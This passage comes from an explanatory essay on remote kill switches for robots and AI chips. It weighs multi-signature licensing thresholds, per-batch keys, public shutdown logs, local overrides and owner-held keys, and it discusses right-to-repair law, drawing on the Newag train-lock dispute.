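One proposed remedy is to require several key-holders to agree before a chip can be disabled. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a chip could accept a licence signed by any one of several major states. The chip would then stop working only if all of those states refused to sign, but any one of them could also keep a smuggled chip running.

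This trade-off applies to any licence-based switch. Suppose five organisations hold keys to a robot fleet:

| Signatures each licence needs | Holders who must refuse before honest owners' robots stop | Keys a thief must steal to license a stolen robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two numbers always add up to six. In general, if there are *n* holders and a licence needs *k* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 holders can stop the fleet by refusing to sign, and a thief needs *k* keys. Changing *k* improves one protection but weakens the other. Adding holders can improve both, but then more organisations have to respond every time a robot needs a licence.

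Suppose a switch sends a stop command that must be signed with three of five keys, each held by a different person. A thief would need three keys to stop the fleet, and three holders could block a justified stop by refusing to sign.

Dividing the key among several holders can help a lot against theft. If each holder has a 2% chance of losing their key in a year (an invented figure), a fleet with one key has a 2% chance of losing it, while the chance of losing at least three keys out of five is about 1 in 13,000. This assumes the losses are independent. If all five holders use the same software, a single flaw could expose every key.

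Aarne and Petrie also consider what happens when the holders disagree. If every state has to sign each update to the rules in the chips, and the chips lock when the current version expires, one state could demand concessions by refusing to sign. It could do even more harm if it had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would disable only the other states' chips. They suggest letting a majority extend the old rules, but with only three states, two could use this power against the third.

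No one has built such a system for AI chips. Ansari rates this kind of joint control as speculative and lists how to handle an unresponsive key-holder as an open question.

A robot company can start simply by letting a single employee stop a stolen robot after its owner reports the theft, because the stop is urgent and affects only one owner. Stopping the whole fleet is rarely necessary and should require several people in different places.

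### Separate keys, public records and local overrides

Giving each batch of robots its own key limits what a thief can do with one key. If a maker divides 10,000 robots into 20 equal batches, one stolen key can stop only 500. But the keys have to be kept in separate places, and no single login should let anyone use them all.

Separate keys can fail, as Unitree's did. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., until the company fixed its cloud service in July 2026, the service gave a G1 robot's secret key to anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot.

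A public log of every shutdown would make misuse easier to notice. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose false website certificates. A log would have shown the Texas dealership within minutes that someone was disabling cars. But a log reveals misuse only after it happens, and only if the robot refuses any stop command that isn't in the log. It wouldn't have revealed the locks in the Newag trains, because those locks needed no command. A detailed log could also embarrass owners, for example by showing who had missed a payment, so the public version should leave out their identities.

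A local override lets someone standing next to a robot restart it after a remote shutdown. It would have helped the stranded drivers in Texas, but it would help a thief just as much. One compromise is to let the override work once, for perhaps 24 hours, before the robot needs permission again. That would give an honest owner time to call the maker, but it would be too long for a robot that carries a weapon.

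Aarne and Petrie propose a similar safeguard for AI chips, under which a chip without a current licence could always run some small or previously approved computations. They admit that this would be very hard to build into early versions.

### Giving owners the key

If the owner holds the key, the maker can't use the switch to punish the owner for blocking data collection or going to an independent workshop. California's phone kill-switch law, which applied to new smartphones from July 2015, comes close to this arrangement. The owner can turn the lock off and restore the phone after recovering it, and the law limits when government agencies can use the switch to interrupt service.

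Owner-held keys also have weaknesses. Owners lose passwords, and phone thieves already trick or threaten people into handing theirs over. It can be unclear who the owner is when someone leases a robot or buys it on credit. An owner who has removed a safety limit won't switch off their own robot to protect other people. The maker still controls the updates and could hide a lock in one.

The owner of an ordinary robot should probably hold the key that disables it if it is stolen. The maker or a regulator might keep a separate power to stop robots with a dangerous fault. The law should limit that power by requiring safeguards such as written reasons, advance notice unless the danger is immediate, and a quick way to appeal. A maker that wrongly stops a robot should have to compensate the owner.

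Legal limits work only against someone a court can reach. They might deter a domestic maker but would do little against a thief or a foreign government, so they can't replace technical limits. They can also be slow. Newag's customers first reported locked trains years ago, and the courts still don't seem to have settled who was responsible.

### The right to repair

Right-to-repair campaigners say owners should be able to fix their own machines or take them to any competent repairer. If only the maker can clear a lock, it can charge whatever the owner will pay to get the machine working again. The owner may also be left with a useless machine if the maker goes out of business.

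In a separate case, the EU's highest court ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (reconstruct readable code from it) to correct errors, and may disable a function that stops it from working properly. Newag argues that this ruling doesn't protect Dragon Sector, because the experts unlocked trains without changing the program and so didn't correct an error. Woźniak replies that they had to understand the program to find out what was wrong.

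Makers say outside repairs can be dangerous. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) says that unauthorised changes to control systems endanger passengers and that the company can't be responsible for the resulting faults. It also accuses the experts of infringing Newag's copyright and of publicly explaining how to hack trains, including other makers' trains that use the same controllers.

The safety argument has some merit, since the diesel trucks described earlier show that many owners will remove a control that protects other people. But a secret lock that stops a train at a competitor's workshop doesn't make anyone safer. Out of respect for the certification rules, Dragon Sector also left a train locked if unlocking it meant changing the program, because the train's software would then have needed to be certified again.

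In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, examined manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs and found "scant evidence" to support them. Its report dealt mainly with products such as phones and cars. A strong robot is more dangerous than a phone, so its manufacturer has a better case for restricting changes to safety limits, but not for stopping an independent workshop from replacing a battery, reading fault codes or clearing a lock after a repair.

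The EU's right-to-repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, makes a similar distinction. It bars makers of the products it covers from using software or hardware to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate and objective reason. It covers washing machines, phones and several other products, but not humanoids or robot dogs.

A robot maker could satisfy most repairers without giving up control of safety. An independent workshop would get whatever it needs to diagnose and fix the robot, but only a qualified person could change a safety limit, and every change would leave a permanent record. The maker should also publish every condition that can lock the robot, so that an owner whose robot stops after a repair can tell whether it is broken or locked.
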